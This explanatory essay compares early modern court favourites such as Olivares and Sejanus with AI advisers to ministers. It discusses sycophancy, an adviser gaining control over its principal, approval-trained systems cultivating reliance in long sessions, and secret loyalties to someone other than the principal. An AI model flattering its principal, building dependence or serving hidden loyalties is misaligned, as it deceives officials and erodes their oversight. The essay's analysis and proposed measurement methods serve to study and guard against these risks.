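# Court favourites and AI advisers: where the comparison holds and where it fails

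## What a court favourite was and what the comparison with AI claims

A court favourite was a ruler's close companion or minister who held great political power through the ruler's personal trust. The ruler kept the title and the right to decide, but the favourite settled much of what the ruler signed. Many monarchies had favourites, but historians associate them most with western Europe between about 1600 and 1660, when Cardinal Richelieu served Louis XIII of France, the Count-Duke of Olivares served Philip IV of Spain, and the Duke of Buckingham served James I of England and then his son Charles I. In Spain, a favourite who acted as chief minister was called a *valido*.

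The comparison with AI arises because some ministers and heads of government now put questions to AI systems and use the answers. The claim is that an AI system that only advises could end up governing, as the favourites did, through a person who still holds the office. Whether this could happen depends on what gave the favourites their power and whether the same causes apply when the adviser is a machine.

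### The age of the favourite

Favourites had "permanent access to the ruler" in common, according to the historian L.W.B. Brockliss, quoted in The Irish Times' review of *The World of the Favourite*, the 1999 collection he edited with J.H. Elliott. Beyond that, historians disagree about whom to count, as the London Review of Books' essay on the collection explains. Linda Levy Peck thought intimacy was the key to a favourite's power. Brockliss found that most minister-favourites were not intimates of their monarchs and that the relationship was mostly one of business. Antonio Feros thought modern historians had divided the type too finely, since people at the time used *privado*, *valido* and prime minister for the same character at court, someone who enjoyed the monarch's confidence and therefore played a key part in government. Feros's broad sense is the useful one for a comparison with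 AI because it requires the monarch's trust but not affection.

The French historian Jean Bérenger, whose 1974 article opened the modern debate, argued that so many favourites appeared at once because government had grown complex enough for a third party to come between sovereign and subjects. He preferred this structural explanation to the more obvious one, that the kings were weak. I.A.A. Thompson, a specialist on Spain, placed the *valido* in "a window of transition between a private and public bureaucracy", when the royal household could no longer run the state and the offices that later ran it did not yet exist.

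The era of powerful favourites ended differently in each country. When Cardinal Mazarin, Richelieu's successor, died in 1661, the 22-year-old Louis XIV decided to direct the government himself. He kept powerful ministers for finance and the army but gave none of them control of the whole government. In England an assassin killed Buckingham in 1628, and later ministers found that they needed Parliament's support as well as the king's. Spain's last real *valido* was Luis de Haro, Olivares's nephew and successor. Either the ruler took back the work and divided it, or the minister had to answer to a second body, and neither change required favourites to become less able or less ambitious.

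Parallels outside this period are looser. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has used the Roman emperor Tiberius and Sejanus, the administrator he trusted and then put to death in AD 31, as a warning about AI. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws on Chinese ministers and palace officials who controlled the emperor's paperwork. *The Ottoman Revolution of 1661* applies the European work on favourites to Sultan Mehmed IV and his grand viziers from the Köprülü family, but notes that Europe had no equivalent of the grand vizier's office or of a court based in the harem.

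### How far to trust the stories

Much of the surviving testimony about favourites comes from people who hated them and had reasons to exaggerate. Perry, in *Literature and Favoritism in Early Modern England*, argues that attacks on corrupt favourites were the period's most important unofficial way to voice unease about personal monarchy itself. A writer could criticise the king's government by criticising the man who had misled the king. Blaming favourites suited kings too. After Buckingham's death people at court remarked that there was "none now to impute our faults unto", words that Rogers (1999), in *Scapegoats of history*, attributes to Thomas Wentworth. Wentworth, later Earl of Strafford, became such a scapegoat himself, and Parliament had him executed in 1641.

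The theatre distorted the picture further. Blair Worden's study of the English stage treats the wicked favourite as partly a stock type, like the stage Puritan, though he allows that dramatists could not have invented favouritism. Feros's essay, *Images of Evil, Images of Kings* (1999), starts from an older observation that English playwrights showed the favourite as an evil counsellor and usurper, while Spanish playwrights sought sympathy for the king and the friend he loved. Both groups believed they faced a similar political phenomenon and drew on the same stories, including that of Sejanus. If playwrights could reach such different verdicts from the same material, a verdict alone is poor evidence of how much power a favourite had.

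A contemporary's statement that a minister "ruled the king" is weak evidence by itself of who made the decisions. Details of procedure are better evidence, such as who brought the papers, who could get into the room, and what happened when king and minister disagreed. Claims that an AI decided a policy seem to call for the same caution. An official whose policy has failed may find it convenient to blame the software, and the official's opponents may enjoy saying that a chatbot wrote the policy.

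### What an AI adviser does

An AI adviser is an AI system that informs, summarises, drafts or recommends for a decision-maker but does not hold the power to decide. The person or body it works for is called the principal. Most current advisers use a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce a plausible continuation of any text it receives. It answers a question by producing a piece of a word at a time.

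In an office the question usually comes with documents. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a review of practice in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, describes tools that do research for officials, summarise long papers, suggest ideas and, on request, write up the result as a cabinet note. Many such tools work by retrieval. The software searches a store of documents, ranks the passages by how well they seem to match the question, and passes the top few to the model, which writes its answer from them. The official who reads the answer does not see the lower-ranked passages, or any documents that were never in the store, unless they go looking.

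A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so the developer (the organisation that trains the model and can change or withdraw it) adds further training. In one widely used method, people compare several answers to the same question and mark which they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Niu points out that this rewards answers that look good to the person judging them, which are not always true. If judges prefer confident answers, or answers that repeat their own opinions, the training favours those answers. Researchers call the resulting tendency to please or flatter the user sycophancy. Developers also train on tasks with checkable answers, such as computer code that has to run, so human approval is only one of several influences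 on the model.

In a small test, AlgorithmWatch asked language models which policy position the evidence most strongly supported, and varied the name of the politician who would receive the answer. In one case, changing the recipient from a Social Democrat to a Christian Democrat reversed the reply, even though the request repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. Adjusting one's reading of the evidence to suit the listener was a familiar practice at court. Changing the name had no such effect in other cases, and the test could not establish that training on approval caused the reversal.

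### Influence and control

Every useful adviser influences some decisions, which is harmless in itself. An adviser has control, rather than just influence, if decisions follow the adviser's direction even where it departs from the principal's aims, and the principal either cannot notice this or would lose too much by dismissing the adviser.

1. Would the decision change if the adviser wanted something else?
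2. Could the ruler find out, and dismiss the adviser at a bearable cost?

Control requires a yes to the first question and a no to the second. For a machine, "wanted" need not imply desires. It is enough to suppose that training had left the same system, given the same facts, leaning towards a different answer.

In an invented case, a provincial governor has money to dredge one of two harbours. Her AI adviser summarises the engineers' reports and recommends the north harbour, and she signs. The adviser could have favoured the south harbour instead. If she knows the coast and remembers that the large ships all use the north, she would have sent that recommendation back, so the adviser has at most some influence. If she reads only the summary, she would have signed for the south just as readily, and the answer to the first question is yes.

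Whether the adviser has control or only influence depends on whether she could discover a slant and do without the adviser. Suppose the harbour master also writes to her every month with his own tonnage figures, so a slanted summary would soon look odd, and two clerks could prepare the file by hand in ten days. The adviser then has a great deal of influence but no control. Now suppose the clerks have retired and not been replaced, the harbour master's letters reach her only through the adviser's summaries, and forty other files are due this month. She would probably never learn of the slant, and if she did, she might keep the adviser anyway. The adviser now has control, even if the north harbour was the right choice and the adviser has never given her a bad recommendation.

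It follows that a record of good advice cannot rule out control. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, builds a mathematical model on a similar thought. He observes that being free to ignore advice is a property of a single exchange, while safety has to hold over a whole relationship, in which the share of advice a person follows can drift upwards. He therefore measures a person's power by what that person can still guarantee, whatever the adviser says:

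W = max over π of min over σ of V(π, σ)

Here π is the person's own plan of action, σ is the adviser's choice of messages, and V is how well things turn out by the person's own standards. The person picks the best plan against the worst messages the adviser could send, so the measure falls when an adviser becomes able to do harm, even if the adviser never does any. Oberman connects this with the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination, according to which a servant with a kind master is still unfree. The model is deliberately simple. On each occasion the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done without it. This leaves out someone who learns from the advice and forms a third plan. Good principals often do this, so the model probably overstates the danger to them.

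An assessor can put both questions to a real office. For the first, the strongest evidence would come from a trial that reverses the recommendation in some files before they reach the principal, with safeguards to stop any resulting decision from taking effect. If the principal signs the altered files, that counts towards control; if the principal sends them back with reasons, it counts against. For the second, the assessor should ask which errors people have caught, who caught them and what source they used, and then how a week without the system would affect the office's work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, offers a rough scale for that effect. It runs from users who treat the assistant as one tool among many and function normally without it to users who cannot function without it. The scale describes individuals, so an office would need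 to add deadlines and lost staff.

Not all favourites count as controllers under this test. Rogers stresses that they had no army and no party, and that the prince who had raised them could break them at any moment. On the Day of Dupes, in 1630, Louis XIII's mother believed her son had promised to dismiss Richelieu, and the king snubbed the cardinal in front of the court. That night he sent for Richelieu and told him that nothing had changed. Perhaps losing Richelieu would have done the king too much harm, or perhaps he agreed with the cardinal's policy and preferred him to his mother. The anecdote fits both explanations, but the first makes Richelieu a case of control and the second a case of strong influence.

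### How to test the comparison

In an argument from analogy, two things are alike in known respects and one has a further feature, so we infer that the other probably has it too. The strength of the argument depends on whether the known likenesses are relevant to the further feature, not only on how many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives a cautionary example. In 1785 Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons, and he concluded that they might well have inhabitants. He was right about the likenesses, but they had little to do with what makes a planet habitable.

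The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter standard. She distinguished horizontal relations, the likenesses between two cases, from vertical relations, the connections between features within each case. She required that the shared features be causally connected to the feature one wants to carry over, and that no essential part of the original cause be known to be missing from the new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the causal requirement too narrow as a general rule, since it would exclude good analogies in mathematics. It seems about right here, though, because a claim about how advisers gain power is a causal claim. Gentner and Smith (2012) illustrate the underlying point with a dishwasher, which may look like a clothes dryer but works quite differently.

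Olivares, the favourite of Philip IV of Spain, used to hurry about the palace with state papers stuck in his hatband. An AI adviser also handles state papers, but that alone is a superficial similarity. It matters only if handling the papers helped give Olivares his hold over the king, and if it would give software a hold over the people it advises in the same way. Even then, the analogy would show only that control by an AI adviser is worth investigating. Estimating how likely it is would require evidence about actual systems.

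Four conditions at court are candidates for such causes:

- Dependence: the ruler could not get the work of government done without the favourite.
- Isolation: people who might have given other advice, or a warning, could not reach the ruler.
- Control of information: what the ruler knew of the realm came through the favourite's hands.
- A ruler unable to judge: the ruler lacked the knowledge, time or interest to tell good advice from bad.

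Against these stand four differences, any of which might remove one of the causes or put another in its place:

- An AI adviser has no evident ambition and no followers, whereas a favourite had a family to enrich and a patronage network, people who owed him their posts and supported him in return.
- One AI model can advise many principals at the same time, while a favourite served one ruler.
- Software can be copied, so a principal who seeks a second opinion may be asking the same adviser twice.
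- A developer stands behind the adviser and can alter it, and Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that an AI system could carry a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent principal.

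## Does the ruler depend on the adviser?

A ruler depends on an adviser to the extent that doing without the adviser would cause problems. One problem is delay, because someone else must do the work or it has to wait. Another is lack of skill, if the people who once did the work have forgotten how or never learned. The third is habit, if the ruler could still judge the papers but has stopped doing so. Two more clerks may make up for the delay, while retraining takes months, and the habit might fade within days once the adviser is gone.

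A ruler depends on an adviser to the extent that the ruler would struggle to work without them. Reliance is different: it is the share of decisions that follow the advice without independent judgement. A minister might accept an AI adviser's view on every routine grant and lose little if it vanished, because a deputy could settle the grants in an afternoon. Another might reject half of its proposals and still be unable to work without its summaries. Reliance is easier to measure, and it probably increases dependence over time, since people who stop making their own judgements get less practice at it.

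### Olivares and Philip IV

Philip IV became king of Spain in 1621, aged sixteen, and ordered every paper needing his signature to go to Olivares first. Olivares was *valido* from 1622 to 1643. He woke the king, discussed the day's events with him, and then worked, often until eleven at night. They met three times a day in the early years, and later only once. Olivares also created small committees, called juntas, to reach decisions faster than the established councils, and by the 1630s he had packed them with his own men. The king still signed, but Olivares had taken over most of the preparation of decisions and much of the administration that carried them out.

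Olivares offered to resign in 1626, after the provinces had resisted his plan for each of them to supply a fixed quota of soldiers. King Philip refused, perhaps because he could not manage without Olivares, or only because he agreed with the policy. By 1640 Catalonia and Portugal were in revolt, and over the next two years Olivares's mental health declined and many Castilian nobles turned against him. Philip reluctantly parted with him in January 1643, under pressure from a court intrigue led by Queen Isabel.

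Philip could dismiss Olivares, at least by 1643, which counts against the idea that Olivares controlled him. But he then turned to another *valido*, Olivares's nephew Luis de Haro. Olivares had not chosen Haro, whom he had in effect disinherited by legitimising a son in 1641. This makes it less likely that Olivares simply handed on his position, and it suggests that Philip needed someone in the role. Philip had become king at sixteen, and Olivares had prepared his papers for two decades, so the king had had little practice at governing alone.

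One succession is weak evidence, and Philip may simply have thought that kings governed through favourites, as his father had with the Duke of Lerma. Still, the case shows how a ruler can continue to depend on the work a favourite did after that favourite has gone. An office that can replace one AI model with another may likewise still depend on AI, so the assessor should ask whether it could manage without any model.

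### How reliance grows in Oberman's model

Oberman, whose measure of what a person can still guarantee appeared above, also models how reliance changes over a relationship. Let e be the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). After each exchange, or round, it becomes:

e(next) = (1 − d)e + h(1 − e)

The term d is decay, the fraction of existing reliance that fades in a round. The term h is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance, and Oberman gives flattering and engaging messages a high value. The model multiplies h by 1 − e, the share of behaviour that is still independent, so reliance grows more slowly as independence shrinks. A message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway, and someone who checks each recommendation for harm would then find nothing wrong. Oberman gives the example of a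 driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later could not work out the route alone.

With invented values (not Oberman's) of h = 0.10, d = 0.02 and a starting reliance of 0.05, reliance after one round is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95, or about 0.14. After ten rounds it is about 0.62, and it levels off towards h/(h + d), or 0.83, where growth and decay balance. If the adviser stops building reliance after the tenth round, only the 2% decay remains, and reliance takes about 34 rounds to halve and about 124 to return to 0.05. Reliance falls more slowly than it grew because h was set five times as high as d, and nobody seems to have measured either number in a government office.

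The more a person relies on the adviser, the less they can guarantee themselves, because their own plan governs only the remaining share of their behaviour. In Oberman's simplest example, someone chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and the adviser pushes the easy one. Alone, the person would secure 1 every round. At reliance e, they can count on an average of only 1 − e, or 0.38 when e is 0.62.

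The general proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done, which is realistic for software that can write any text. An adviser with more influence can then imitate one with less by sometimes recommending what the person already intended to do. More reliance therefore never reduces the range of outcomes the adviser could bring about, and never improves the outcome the person can guarantee. Losses can also compound, because one bad turn can spoil all the rounds after it. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before, Oberman's bound allows a loss of up to half of what the person could have obtained, even at a reliance of only 0.05.

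Oberman then asks when an adviser trained to win approval would gain from building reliance. He assumes that people who already defer to the adviser rate the same answer more highly. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval now and raises it later. In his worked example, the immediate loss is 0.10. Starting from zero reliance, the message adds 0.01 to approval in every later round, and each round counts for 5% less than the previous one. A message sent in the first round of a 15-round session gains about 0.097 over the remaining 14 rounds, slightly less than the initial loss. In a 16-round session it gains about 0.102. The best strategy for winning approval therefore builds no reliance in a 15-round session but some in a 16-round session.

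The exact switching point applies only to this example, but the same system, with the same rewards, could behave differently once it has a longer memory or a longer relationship with the user, so a test in short sessions could miss the change. Whether a real system has this incentive depends on its training. If the developer scores each answer separately, an answer gets no credit for approval in later rounds, so training does not reward cultivating reliance. Reliance could still grow because the advice is usually good, which seems the more likely cause in most offices.

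### What a cap and a reset achieve

A safety check at the start of a deployment offers little protection in this model. The assessor may correctly find that the user ignores the advice, but the user's reliance can then grow even though every message passes the same check. Oberman examines two safeguards that act throughout the relationship.

A cap is a limit on reliance that the conversation cannot change. An office might approximate one by requiring officials to decide a fixed share of files without the system. The cap limits how far the person's guarantee can fall, but it may have to be very low. When each round counts for 10% less than the last, even a cap of 0.10 is too loose for Oberman's general bound to rule out the loss of everything. A cap also cannot undo the results of earlier advice, such as money a governor has spent dredging the wrong harbour. Unless the cap is very tight, an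 approval-seeking adviser still gains by building reliance up to it.

A reset returns reliance to its starting level after a set number of rounds. If resets are frequent enough, building reliance is never worthwhile, as in the 15-round session. But a reset does not limit how high reliance climbs between resets, and it helps little if the user starts out trusting. Oberman describes it as a memory wipe, but wiping the software's memory leaves the official's habits in place. A real reset would probably need a break for the official as well.

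Both safeguards have drawbacks. A cap blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset erases memory that makes the system useful. The people who enforce a cap may also use the system. Neither safeguard restores lost skill, because in the model the person's unaided ability is fixed. Oberman acknowledges this limit, which matters here because lost skill may be the hardest part of dependence to repair.

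The model is better as a guide to what to watch than as a forecast. It leaves out the third plan that a person might form from the advice, other advisers, and any change in what the person wants. It also reduces trust to a single number, though a minister may trust the system on statistics and ignore it on appointments. An office where several people argue over the advice could behave quite differently from the model.

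### Loss of skill among AI users

Experiments can at least show whether people do worse when an assistant disappears. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the control groups never had it. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone faced the last three problems alone. The table gives the average share of those three problems that people solved or skipped.

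| Task | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with an unaided pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first row is probably overstated. The researchers dropped people who could not solve a few of the early problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers, so more of them stayed in the experiment. When the second experiment screened people with an unaided pretest, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

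How people used the assistant may also matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison cannot show that asking for hints protected them.

The sessions lasted around 15 minutes and the test followed immediately. Adults do not forget how to do fractions in that time, so these results look more like lost effort than lost skill. The extra skipping in two of the three experiments also suggests this. Participants faced no penalty for wrong answers, whereas an official usually does. The experiments are fairly good evidence that people quickly form a habit of relying on the assistant, but they cannot show the effects of a year of use.

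Evidence on learners is more worrying. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, describes an experiment on almost 1,000 high school students. Those with unrestricted use of a GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher than a control group in practice but 17% lower in an exam taken without it. In a randomised study of 52 software developers learning a new programming library, those with AI help scored about 50% on a later quiz and those without it about 67%. The review distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an ability, from never-skilling, the failure to acquire one. The students and developers fit the second description, and so perhaps does a king who takes the throne at sixteen and sends his papers to a minister. In a modern office, the people most at risk would be junior officials who have only ever edited AI-written summaries.

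Other experiments find no such harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants completed a problem-solving task, some with AI, and then answered questions about it without help. Using AI did not lower scores in either education group, and it modestly raised those of the less educated. This too was a short-run test, and the questions covered the task participants had just done, so it measured what they had taken in more than whether they could do a new task alone.

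Assisted results are a poor guide to unaided ability. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles while using AI overstated how well they did afterwards without it. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the AI may not have caused the difference. Even so, a head of office who judges staff by their assisted work will probably overestimate what they could do alone.

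The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review's figures cover 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly.

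A Norwegian trial found contrary evidence. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group from before to after. The trial could have missed a small loss of skill, because the less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout and some of them did few examinations in the last phase.

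Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish study measured doctors' unaided work while they were still using AI in other examinations, whereas their own study measured it after the AI had gone. They suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. If so, it is more like a habit than a lost skill. This is only partly reassuring for an office that uses its adviser every day, because if the adviser failed unexpectedly, people would have to work unaided before they had time to recover.

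### Accepting advice without checking it

People may also stop judging for themselves while the system is still available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer any question. Access to AI advice almost ended their willingness to decline, even though the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy earned them nothing, people with the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have abandoned correct answers they would have given without it. Paying participants for accuracy led them to rely on the AI less and override it more often, which shows that they had kept the ability to judge and used it more when they had a reason to.

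*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes the study whose participants were closest to real leaders. Nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia, then either discussed it with peers or consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. The study covered only one forecast about one company, and the optimistic forecasts might have looked better if the share price had soared. But it does show that senior people can become overconfident after consulting an AI.

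None of these studies observed a minister or head of government with a staff, and their results apply differently to leaders and staff. The findings on skill apply mainly to staff, especially new recruits, because most leaders do not write the summaries themselves. A minister who gave up drafting years ago loses no skill when software takes over the work from a private secretary, but the private office may. The findings on uncritical acceptance could apply to the leader directly. Ministers have to answer for mistakes, which should encourage them to check, as payment did in the experiments. But they may have only a few minutes for each file and may have left office before a mistake is discovered. Following a more able adviser can also be sensible, so frequent agreement does not prove uncritical acceptance.

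### What to measure

An assessor can start with the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject or substantially change. The count should include drafts that go out unaltered, since a draft can settle a matter before anyone records a decision. But the rate alone doesn't show whether officials are catching errors. Suppose an office receives 200 recommendations in a month, ten of them wrong, and officials change ten. The override rate is 5% whether they caught every error or changed ten sound recommendations and let all the errors through.

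The assessor could tell the two cases apart by running the trial with altered files, proposed earlier, and comparing how often officials reject altered and unaltered recommendations. If the two rates are about the same, reliance is high. Repeating the trial every few months would show whether reliance is rising or falling, and repeating it after a planned break would show how fast reliance fades, which is the decay term in Oberman's model.

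To measure dependence, researchers have to observe the office working without the system. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes introducing a tool to teams in random order, so that at any given time some have used it for months and others not at all. Researchers would keep the test cases comparable and track how much each team relies on the tool and how much its members still practise without it. Comparing unaided work before and after adoption is easier, but it cannot separate lost skill from lower effort or harder cases, which is the problem with the Polish study. Unplanned outages can also mislead, because a change of system or a run of difficult tasks may cause both the outage and the poor work.

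A minister's private office is too small for a randomised trial. It could instead record its unaided performance before adopting the system, then work without the system for a fortnight twice a year on similar files. If the work is sound but late, the office mainly lacks time and could hire people. Errors that cluster in the first days and then disappear suggest that staff had got into the habit of relying on the system. If errors persist when staff have extra time, the office has probably lost the skill or never had it. This result is the strongest evidence that the system has control, because the office could not stop using it without a long period of bad work. If quality holds and the delay is only a few days, the office is not very dependent, however often it follows the advice.

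## Is the ruler cut off from other people?

A ruler who depends on an adviser can still find out that the advice is bad if somebody else is able to say so, but an isolated ruler loses that chance. A ruler can become isolated because the adviser keeps people away or because the ruler no longer wants to see them. Sejanus, minister to the Roman emperor Tiberius, is the usual example of an adviser who kept people away, but the evidence is almost as consistent with Tiberius no longer wanting to see them.

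### Tiberius on Capri

Sejanus commanded the praetorian guard, which protected the emperor and, with 10,000 men, was the only significant military force in Italy. In AD 26 Tiberius, aged 66, left Rome, and the next year he settled on the island of Capri. He governed from a distance for the rest of his life and never entered the city again. In the traditional account, Sejanus had persuaded him to leave. With Tiberius away from Rome, Sejanus could decide who saw him, as the Duke of Lerma later did with Philip III of Spain. Soldiers carried most of the letters, so those would pass through Sejanus's hands too. He also hoped that Tiberius, ageing and living quietly, would hand over more of the work.

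Tiberius took few people with him. The Roman historian Tacitus lists one senator, one high-ranking knight besides Sejanus, and some men of letters, mostly Greeks, for conversation. On the way south, rocks fell from the roof of a cave where the party was dining, and soldiers found Sejanus on his hands and knees, shielding the emperor with his body. In Champlin's retelling (*Seianus Augustus*, 2012), Tiberius trusted Sejanus completely from then on. Distance then made it harder for anyone to contradict what Sejanus told him about his enemies.

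Sejanus had already turned people against each other without keeping them apart. He gave Tiberius and Agrippina, the widow of the emperor's adopted son Germanicus, reason to avoid each other. According to Tacitus, Sejanus's agents posed as her friends and warned her that Tiberius might poison her. She ate nothing at dinner, and when Tiberius noticed and passed her some fruit himself, she handed it to her servants untasted. He then remarked to his mother that nobody should be surprised if he dealt harshly with a woman who took him for a poisoner.

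Cassius Dio writes in book 58 of his *Roman History* that Tiberius's companions told Sejanus everything the emperor said and did, while nobody told Tiberius what Sejanus was doing. Dio adds that in Rome, Sejanus seemed to be the emperor and Tiberius "a kind of island potentate".

Tiberius destroyed Sejanus in AD 31. He made him consul, then alternately praised and snubbed him for months, and sent Rome contradictory reports about his own health so that nobody knew what to expect. He secretly gave command of the guard to another officer, Macro, and spread a rumour that Sejanus was about to receive the tribunician power, which would have made him co-ruler in name. On 18 October Macro delivered a long letter from Tiberius to the Senate and sent the guardsmen outside back to their camp with a promise of rewards. In the letter Tiberius mixed other business with mild criticism of Sejanus, and ordered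 the senators to keep him under guard only at the end. They had him executed the same day. Tiberius had ships ready in case the plan failed, and watched from a cliff for the signal. He was able to get rid of his favourite, but he plainly thought he might lose his throne in the attempt.

### How the emperor found out

Tiberius was not completely cut off, because he found out that his adviser Sejanus was a threat. The best-known explanation of how he found out comes from Josephus, in *The Antiquities of the Jews*. Antonia, the widow of the emperor's brother, discovered that Sejanus was plotting against Tiberius. She wrote a full account and gave it to Pallas, her most trusted servant, who took it to the emperor on Capri. If Josephus is right, one letter that bypassed Sejanus was enough to end his power.

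Nicols (1975), in *Antonia and Sejanus*, argues that the story is probably a later invention, though many modern historians have accepted it. Josephus wrote some sixty years after the event and tells it as an aside in the adventures of the Jewish prince Agrippa, whom Antonia had helped. Agrippa was probably the source, and he was in Palestine when Sejanus fell. Pallas's prominence in the story also suggests a later date, since he was an unknown slave in 31 but a powerful official under Antonia's son, the emperor Claudius. Cassius Dio also mentions a secret letter, but only in an anecdote about the memory of Antonia's secretary, later the emperor Vespasian's mistress, and not in his main account of the fall. Nicols gives good reasons to think that Antonia's part was exaggerated, but does not prove that she never sent a letter.

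The other evidence is not much better. Most of the fifth book of Tacitus's *Annals* is lost, and the surviving part stops before Sejanus's fall. Donne, in *Tacitus*, complains that this leaves us to rely on inferior writers for the conspiracy, many of whom lived long afterwards. Dio wrote about two centuries after the event, and his account of the years 26 to 30 survives only in a patchy later summary. Champlin considers the surviving narratives thoroughly distorted by how the story ended, and finds no good evidence that Sejanus conspired against Tiberius.

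Dio's account also seems inconsistent. He writes that nobody informed Tiberius about Sejanus, then two chapters later that the emperor knew everything about his minister, and does not explain the change. He adds that Tiberius took courage when he heard that people in Rome had begun to avoid Sejanus, so somebody was evidently sending him news. Whether or not Antonia wrote to him, Tiberius was less isolated on Capri than the phrase about the island potentate implies.

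Sejanus may not have caused Tiberius's withdrawal either. Tacitus follows most earlier historians in blaming him for it, but has doubts because Tiberius stayed away for six more years after having him killed. Tacitus suggests that the emperor may have wanted to hide his cruelty and his pleasures. Others said that he was ashamed of his stoop and ulcerated face, or that he could not bear his mother, Livia, who kept reminding him that he owed her the throne. Yet Livia had also restrained Sejanus. Tacitus explains that until her death in AD 29, Tiberius obeyed her out of lifelong habit and Sejanus did not dare to set himself above her. If Tiberius withdrew for his own reasons, Sejanus gained from an isolation he had not created, as an AI adviser could.

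### Harari's argument about autocrats

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his 2024 book *Nexus*, Harari argues that dictators have more to fear from AI than they realise. In a dictatorship all decisions go through one person, so whoever controls that person controls the state. Autocrats also tend to be paranoid, and courtiers have long known how to exploit this. He concludes that an AI could learn to manipulate such a ruler very easily. In a democracy it would have to win over many people and institutions, some of which exist to correct the others' mistakes.

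The point about concentrated power is persuasive, because it is easier to mislead one person than a cabinet, a parliament and the courts, and it matters more when nobody can overrule that person. The point about paranoia is weaker, because a ruler who trusts nobody might also refuse to trust software, particularly if a foreign company made it. Tiberius's suspicions helped Sejanus to ruin Agrippina, but they were just as dangerous to Sejanus once Tiberius began to suspect him. Harari supports his case by recalling that powerful subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, but those are different things, and an assassin does not need to be good at manipulation.

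Sejanus also had soldiers, informers and agents who could pose as friends. An AI that only answers a ruler's questions cannot keep visitors away or send anyone to frighten a relative. If an office lets it manage the diary or answer messages, it could delay a visitor much as a favourite did. Otherwise, rulers can only isolate themselves, by choosing to ask the AI when they would once have asked a person.

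### How a leader could come to prefer the machine

A user would find it easy to choose the AI adviser over a colleague. A colleague has to find time for a meeting, may want something in return, may repeat the conversation to others and may say that the plan is a bad one. The AI adviser is available at any hour and, if its training has rewarded answers that users like, will probably agree more often than the colleague would.

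Suppose a minister talks through 40 decisions a month, 30 with colleagues and 10 with an AI adviser. Colleagues object to 30% of what they hear and the AI to 10%, so the minister hears ten objections, nine from colleagues and one from the AI. A year later, the minister takes 10 decisions to colleagues and 30 to the AI, and hears six objections, three from each. These numbers are invented, but they show that disagreement can fall by 40% even though nobody has kept colleagues away from the minister and they are all as frank as before. In practice, colleagues might also become less frank, since people who rarely see the minister may not want to spend the meeting arguing.

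A minister loses nothing of value if an AI replaces meetings in which officials read out figures. But the meetings most worth keeping are often unpleasant, so the minister may drop them first.

### Experiments on flattering models

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did. If people approved in 40 cases out of 100, for example, the models would approve in about 60. The difference persisted when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

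The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. People who received flattering replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This last result comes closest to supporting the isolation argument, because people became more willing to return to the model after the same replies that had made them less willing to deal with the other person.

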